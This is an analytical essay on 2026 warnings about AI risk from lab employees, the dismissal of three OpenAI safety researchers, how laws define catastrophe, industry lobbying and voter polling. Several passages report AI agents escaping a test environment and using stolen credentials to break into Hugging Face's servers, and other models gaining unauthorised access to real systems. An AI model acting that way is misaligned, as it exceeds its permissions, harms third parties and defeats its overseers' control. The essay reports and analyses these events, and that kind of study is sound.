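The other company heads replied the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30, and in an interview released that day he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had signed the pause letter of March 2023, so his reply was less surprising than Berkowitz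 suggests in describing him as someone who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

### Comparing the explanations

A threshold cascade is one explanation for these events. The others are the attack on Hugging Face, faster progress in AI, company strategy and media attention. In the table, "yes" means the explanation would lead us to expect the observation, and "no" means it gives little extra reason to expect it.

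| Observation | Cascade | Hugging Face attack | Faster progress | Company strategy | Media attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,100 employees signed a statement in July | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's leaders gave warnings before Coxon resigned | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Colleagues backed Coxon by name within a day | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Christiano warned of risk in the very near term | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
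| Coxon had far more readers than earlier researchers who resigned | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Four company heads agreed within nine hours | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The attack on Hugging Face gave people inside and outside the companies a concrete reason to worry. OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic also announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The two announcements came about a week apart, according to PBS, and both companies paused some evaluations. METR published a detailed investigation of the OpenAI case on 26 August.

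But the attack does not explain why so many people spoke on 8 and 9 September. Employees had known about it for weeks, Coxon did not reveal another one, and Hubinger did not connect his estimate to it. The attack better explains the July statement and Amodei's essay.

Faster progress also helps to explain why the warnings multiplied in 2026 rather than 2024. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But the trend had lasted all summer, so it can't explain why things changed on one particular evening. On 30 July, Axios was already reporting strong momentum for a slowdown, which it attributed to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability.

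Christiano is the best example of someone whose assessment seems to have changed. Chivers describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress. In his statement, Christiano cited recent incidents and the prospect of fully automated AI research. He wrote it to explain his new position, but the article presented it as support for Coxon. This is a reason to be careful about cascades that reporters assemble afterwards, since people who reached the same view independently can appear to be following one another.

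Amodei also says that his view changed. He now favours slowing down but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument has merit, because extra time is more useful when researchers have something to study. It is also convenient for him, since his company was behind OpenAI in 2023 and had overtaken it by 2026.

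Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that all companies observe tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf therefore doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

Political pressure also gave the other companies a motive. Berkowitz observes that the midterm elections were 51 days away, and that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their plan was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing and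 pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Company strategy therefore explains the speed and unanimity of 12 September fairly well, but it explains 8 and 9 September poorly. No public relations department would want the head of alignment science to announce, two months before a share sale, that the company had no plan for its most serious problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the companies as already in "full panic" about the public's dislike of AI before Coxon resigned. Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. That doesn't read like a sales pitch, though it is weak evidence of what he would give up, because he had not had to do it.

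Media attention mainly explains who heard the warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with people who had resigned earlier:

| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

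Leike and Sharma were both more senior than Coxon. Sharma's resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril", and at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within the same week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had since turned against data centres. Pollsters first found majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of respondents to one survey were worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry were probably more willing to listen to someone accusing it of recklessness.

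One person can view a post many times, so Lichtenberg is wrong to treat 100 million views as 100 million accounts. People can also oppose a data centre without believing that AI will cause human extinction. The size of the audience can't explain Hubinger's reply, because he posted it in less than an hour and a half, before most of the coverage. The audience may have encouraged people who spoke the next day, since replying to a famous post is a good way to be heard.

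The posts directly support the cascade explanation. Wolfe attached his comment to Hubinger's rather than Coxon's, and Wang attached hers to Coxon's. Wolfe was also noticeably more cautious than Hubinger, as one would expect from someone who would not have gone first. The order in which people spoke fits the theory imperfectly, because Hubinger still had his job and presumably his shares, so he had more to lose than several people who spoke after him. But worrying about misaligned AI was his job, which made it easier for him to say he was worried.

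Lichtenberg also raises a less flattering possibility, the "availability cascade" described by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. In a related process, an information cascade, people copy others instead of relying on their own judgement. Both processes can spread true claims as easily as false ones.

The evidence suggests that the employees were revealing a belief they already held rather than copying one another. Hundreds of them had signed the July statement, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing AI from killing everyone had literally been his day job. If so, their posts are evidence of what people at the companies had thought for some time. Had they been copying, ten posts might contain little more information than the first. Copying is more plausible among the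 public and perhaps among politicians, who had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

The cascade was also far from complete. Zeteo listed nine people, including Coxon, while Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees. In Granovetter's example everyone ends up speaking, but here most people said nothing in public. Some of them must have disagreed, and others may have had thresholds so high that even 142 million views did not prompt them to speak.

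The most likely account combines several of these explanations. The summer's incidents and progress made more employees willing to speak, Coxon and Hubinger then showed that employees could speak bluntly, and an already hostile public gave them a very large audience. The company heads had their own reasons to respond four days later.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after the company heads agreed to slow down, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted on X in September, calling for pacing or raising safety concerns. On 8 October they responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

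The researchers had been close to the summer's events. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the researchers, she also coined "pacing", the term that the July statement made popular.

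The three researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

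OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in the handling of research information that went beyond sharing it with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for speaking out. The company did not tell reporters which policies the researchers had broken. The researchers denied leaking information about new, harder-to-monitor models to the press.

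NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the fired researchers' allegation that OpenAI's stated reasons for dismissing them were pretexts. Outsiders can't test this without seeing the messages and documents involved. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees in detail, and a company can have a fair complaint against someone who is also an inconvenient critic. But the researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation, and people can break a rule in good faith if it is still changing.

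OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has disputed his account.

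These cases suggest that the risk of expressing an opinion has fallen more than the risk of sharing evidence. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. Wang and the others could criticise OpenAI publicly within days of leaving, which the secret exit agreements of earlier years were meant to prevent. But a researcher who gives an outside evaluator details of an incident still has to guess what the company will later consider a breach. Even if OpenAI's version is correct, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow have good reason to share less than they could.

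An opinion from inside a company is also much less useful to outsiders than the information behind it. A regulator can learn from Hubinger's figure of "above 10 per cent" that he is worried, but not which experiments worry him or how other specialists would interpret them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly solve this, because they could examine the information themselves instead of relying on an employee to risk speaking out. The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit such evaluators, and the company said it agreed.

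## How the claim is reworded for governments and voters

The employees who spoke out in September 2026 were mostly addressing people who knew what "alignment" meant. Legislators, shareholders and voters often don't, and each group has a different decision to make, so people warning them choose different words. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that companies are building systems they can't control and don't understand, which experts say could kill everybody. He then asked, "Why would we do that?"

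### One danger in five settings

| Setting | Wording | What the audience has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Science paper by Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" | Whether the problem deserves research and rules |
| OpenAI's safety policy, 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | Whether to release a model |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, 2026 | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Whether to buy shares |
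| Altman's Senate testimony, 2023 | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Whether to legislate |
| Sherman's campaign message, 2026 | "systems that we don't know how to control" | Whether to join in |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because staff need to know when to hold a model back. It also splits loss of control into separate abilities that staff can study, such as replicating without human help and undermining safeguards. A prospectus can be much vaguer because companies list dangers there partly to protect themselves legally.

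At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the discussion moved from human extinction to jobs within a few sentences. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not given his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world. He did not mention extinction in that answer, though he signed a one-sentence statement about it two weeks later.

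Congress has since started using this vocabulary. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley co-sponsored the 2025 bill that defines loss of control. In July 2026, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported a survey in which congressional staff ranked "losing control of AI" among America's most important challenges for the next 250 years. Because the survey asked about such a long period, a staff member could give that answer without thinking that Congress needed to act this year.

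Sherman's version leaves out the most. Some experts do say that AI could kill everybody, but most of those who answer surveys consider it unlikely, and Sherman doesn't mention that. The scientists' phrase is accurate, but a voter could easily hear it without realising that people might die.

### Renaming the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

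In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He wanted the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

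Both explanations kept catastrophic misuse, which fits easily under "security" because it involves an enemy. Loss of control fits less well because the threat comes from the government's own suppliers, and something that has not happened yet is hard to call "demonstrable". But the British institute kept studying scheming and now leads a fund for alignment research. Bias researchers lost more from the British change than catastrophic risk researchers did, because the government explicitly ruled out their subject.

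The US government has also acted in response to dangerous AI abilities while rejecting the language of regulation. In the summer of 2026 it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. After OpenAI got clearance, a White House official denied giving a "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted". According to Transformer, the denial contradicts OpenAI's own statements. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, promised that under Trump there would never be "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, complained that companies were already regulated, but without transparent or complete rules.

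A government that avoids the word "safety" may therefore still restrict a model. But companies then can't predict what would lead to a restriction, and the public can't check whether officials are worried about hackers, China or an AI that escapes control.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

Legislators have to say exactly how much harm they mean. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act now define that harm in nearly the same way, though New York's legislature first passed a different definition.

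| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| How the harm comes about | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | Such a weapon; a serious crime without meaningful human intervention | As in California |
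| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign the act only with amendments that brought it closer to California's. The final version covers smaller disasters and names evasion of control, but it no longer bans companies from releasing dangerous models. It relies mainly on companies publishing their safety plans and reporting incidents.

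The threshold is very low by the standards of the research literature. A bus crash and a fire in the same town could injure 50 people, while the 2022 forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. A low threshold makes sense in a law, because a duty that started at a million deaths would not make companies prepare for smaller disasters. These laws therefore do not show that legislators expect mass death.

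The definition also leaves out several things that worry people in the field. The harm must come from a single incident, so neither a thousand separate deaths nor a gradual, passive loss of control would count. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find elsewhere.

California's SB 53 might not cover an escape that hurts nobody, because it counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents apparently injured no one, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar case in California only if it fit another category. One such category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, though lawyers could dispute whether the case met that definition.

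Enforcement is also uncertain. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model. In July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without any safety information, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. The publication Transformer wrote that it was hard to imagine what would trigger enforcement if this did not.

### The organised opposition

Opponents of such laws describe the concern differently. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in 2023 that AI risk had "developed into a cult". He has since dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The investor Peter Thiel told an audience at Aspen that Pope Leo, who had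 called for oversight of AI, was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent".

These accusations don't fit together well. Cult members sincerely believe something false, whereas a company engaged in regulatory capture promotes whatever suits it. Andreessen's essay allowed for both sincere believers and profiteers who exploit them. That makes the theory hard to disprove, because any warning can be attributed to one group or the other. The theory also doesn't address whether the warnings are correct.

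Ridicule may matter more than the theory. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become an extremely effective insult in Washington. She said that in Silicon Valley it suggests someone who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thinks the stigma steers impressionable young people away from safety work, although technical research is less affected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have publicly supported it.

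The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. It named Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. It also spent $600,000 supporting Jay Feely, a former American football player running for Congress in Arizona.

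Safety groups spend on elections too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer reported in July that Public First had hidden its backing for a Democrat in Colorado by working through a committee focused on Latino voters. Voters would not have guessed from the committee's name that AI was involved.

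That case lends some support to Andreessen's complaint about dark money. It is also awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to be more transparent. The secrecy may have been an ordinary electoral tactic, since a committee with local appeal can be more persuasive than one concerned with AI. If so, this suggests the group did not expect its own cause to win many votes.

Candidates seem to have made a similar judgement. The political scientist Andy Hall found that only 0.7 per cent of Democratic fundraising emails were substantively about AI, though the share was growing fast. When Democrats discussed AI, they usually described it as a tool of money, oligarchy and corruption. Abdul El-Sayed, running for the Senate in Michigan, published a plan for an FDA-style regulator for AI and public ownership through a sovereign wealth fund.

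### Washington and Beijing answer the call for a slowdown

After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February. A ban goes well beyond the slowdown the company heads had asked for and is much closer to the demand in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

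Any such ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and researchers do not agree on one. Laws in California and New York mostly avoid this problem by covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a company can count. A federal ban would also need either the signature of a president who opposes even a slowdown or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override a veto.

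President Trump answered mainly by talking about China. The TechRadar article *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with the July statement, reports that he told journalists the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and said people were stoking fears of things that won't happen.

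Amodei had tried to answer the first objection by proposing that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Trump's reply therefore doesn't address the proposal directly, though he could reasonably doubt that anyone can measure the lead well enough to know how much slowing is safe. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is also true only if the company that finishes first keeps control of its system.

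Chinese officials rejected the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay warns that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he has long supported tighter limits on chips for China. These positions make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington, but they also make it look to Beijing like a way to keep China behind.

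Despite the Chinese statement, the government may take the danger seriously. China signed the Bletchley declaration and has proposed a global body for AI. But if it wants to negotiate limits as an equal, it has little reason to endorse a plan that describes China's success as the threat.

John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that the situation resembled the nuclear arms race. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard publicly described a cobalt bomb that might make the Earth uninhabitable, to show where the technology could lead. Rival powers eventually discussed limits on nuclear weapons because the consequences had become serious enough. Strand thinks restrictions on AI will be hard to maintain until both governments and the main companies negotiate together. The comparison is more useful for understanding the bargaining problem than the danger, since nobody disputed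 that nuclear weapons worked.

### What voters agree with and what they vote on

In American opinion polls from that autumn, most adults expressed concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of adults concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

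"Concerned" is a broad word, and people may feel odd saying no when a pollster has just mentioned human survival. When The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether extinction from AI was *likely*, 27 per cent said it was. The magazine's headline, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), refers to the quarter of all voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their two most important issues.

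If 27 per cent of voters expect extinction and 25 per cent expect it without making AI a top issue, only about 2 per cent expect it and make AI a top issue. Six per cent of all voters put AI in their top two issues, so about a third of that group expect extinction, not much more than the 27 per cent of voters in general. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half. On these numbers, expecting extinction has little to do with whether a voter makes AI a top issue.

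The share of people who treat AI as a priority also depends heavily on how many other priorities the question lets them have:

| Question | Who answered | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should new AI laws be a high priority for the next Congress? | Registered voters, October | About 40% |
| Is AI among the most important issues in your vote? | Adults, October | 35% |
| Is AI a policy priority? | Americans, September | 16% |
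| Is AI one of your top two issues? | Registered voters, May and June | 6% |

*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) both describe the poll of 1,119 adults that produced the October figures. Respondents could call many issues important, and 85 per cent chose the economy, 84 per cent the cost of living and 69 per cent health care, so AI's 35 per cent is less impressive than it looks alone. The 16 per cent comes from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026). Boudreau stresses that the figure had more than doubled since December but was still far below the figures for jobs and living costs.

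All of these questions mention AI or offer it as an option. A harder test is to ask people what matters and let them answer in their own words. When Napolitan News Service (2026) did this with 2,000 registered voters in June, Democrats most often named the economy (30 per cent), Donald Trump (14 per cent) and politics (12 per cent). Earlier, AP-NORC's *2026* let people list up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, and more than four in ten mentioned immigration or health care. Both surveys were before September, so they can't show whether the warnings changed what people raise unprompted.

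People who worry about catastrophic AI risk often mention another concern first. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Fortune (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI ended up. A pollster could accurately count him as worried about jobs, killer machines, or both.

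Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worry that models will harm people on their own. But they want development slowed rather than stopped, which puts them closer to Amodei on this point than to Sanders and Casar.

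Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. Labow found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of Republicans consider the risks very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but the question did not make them give up anything else in exchange.

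Voters' priorities can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans, because most people had not yet felt its effects. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

### Whether to join other campaigns

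Safety groups already have public agreement, but they mostly lack people who will vote or protest because of it. Many people will do so over data centres. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 65 per cent of respondents opposed having one built in their own community, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. By contrast, a San Francisco march in March 2026 against the race to superintelligence drew at most a couple of hundred people.

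Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, wants safety groups to ally with campaigns over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He argues that safety groups alone will never match the industry's money and influence, and that the people AI already harms will fight hardest. He says their complaints stem from something safety advocates also fear, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. Sherman makes a similar case, describing safety as "islands" that need an ocean to connect them.

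Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. He also fears an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints and drops extinction risk when a law is being written. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape the result.

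The two men disagree partly about whether the quiet approach has failed. Transformer says it isn't working, but California's SB 53 is evidence against that, because it put evasion of control into law before any mass movement demanded it. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Experts may have enough influence to get their definitions into a statute but not enough to add a serious restriction.

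A coalition would also have to agree on what to ask for. Sun lists unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists, and defenders of states' rights among the people now opposed to AI. Some of their demands conflict, since some unions defend data centres for the construction work they provide. Other demands may do little about catastrophic risk. Representative Frank Pallone wants a moratorium on data centres because of rising prices, but a company could respond by building abroad. If enough countries imposed moratoriums, a shortage of computing might slow AI down, but a safety group would have used its influence on an indirect measure.

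Credibility is also at risk. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips showed him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted on the PauseAI campaign's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Supporters of a broad movement argue that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. Opponents can reply that few climate activists tell people that everyone they know may die within ten years.

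The Seismic Foundation's poll put extinction last among people's worries about AI, so dropping it may not lose much public attention. A coalition might be the only way to get extinction risk in front of most voters, though probably as a reason to distrust powerful companies, with little of the technical argument. Someone persuaded that way might support inspections of OpenAI but be just as suspicious of an international body of experts, which many safety researchers also want.
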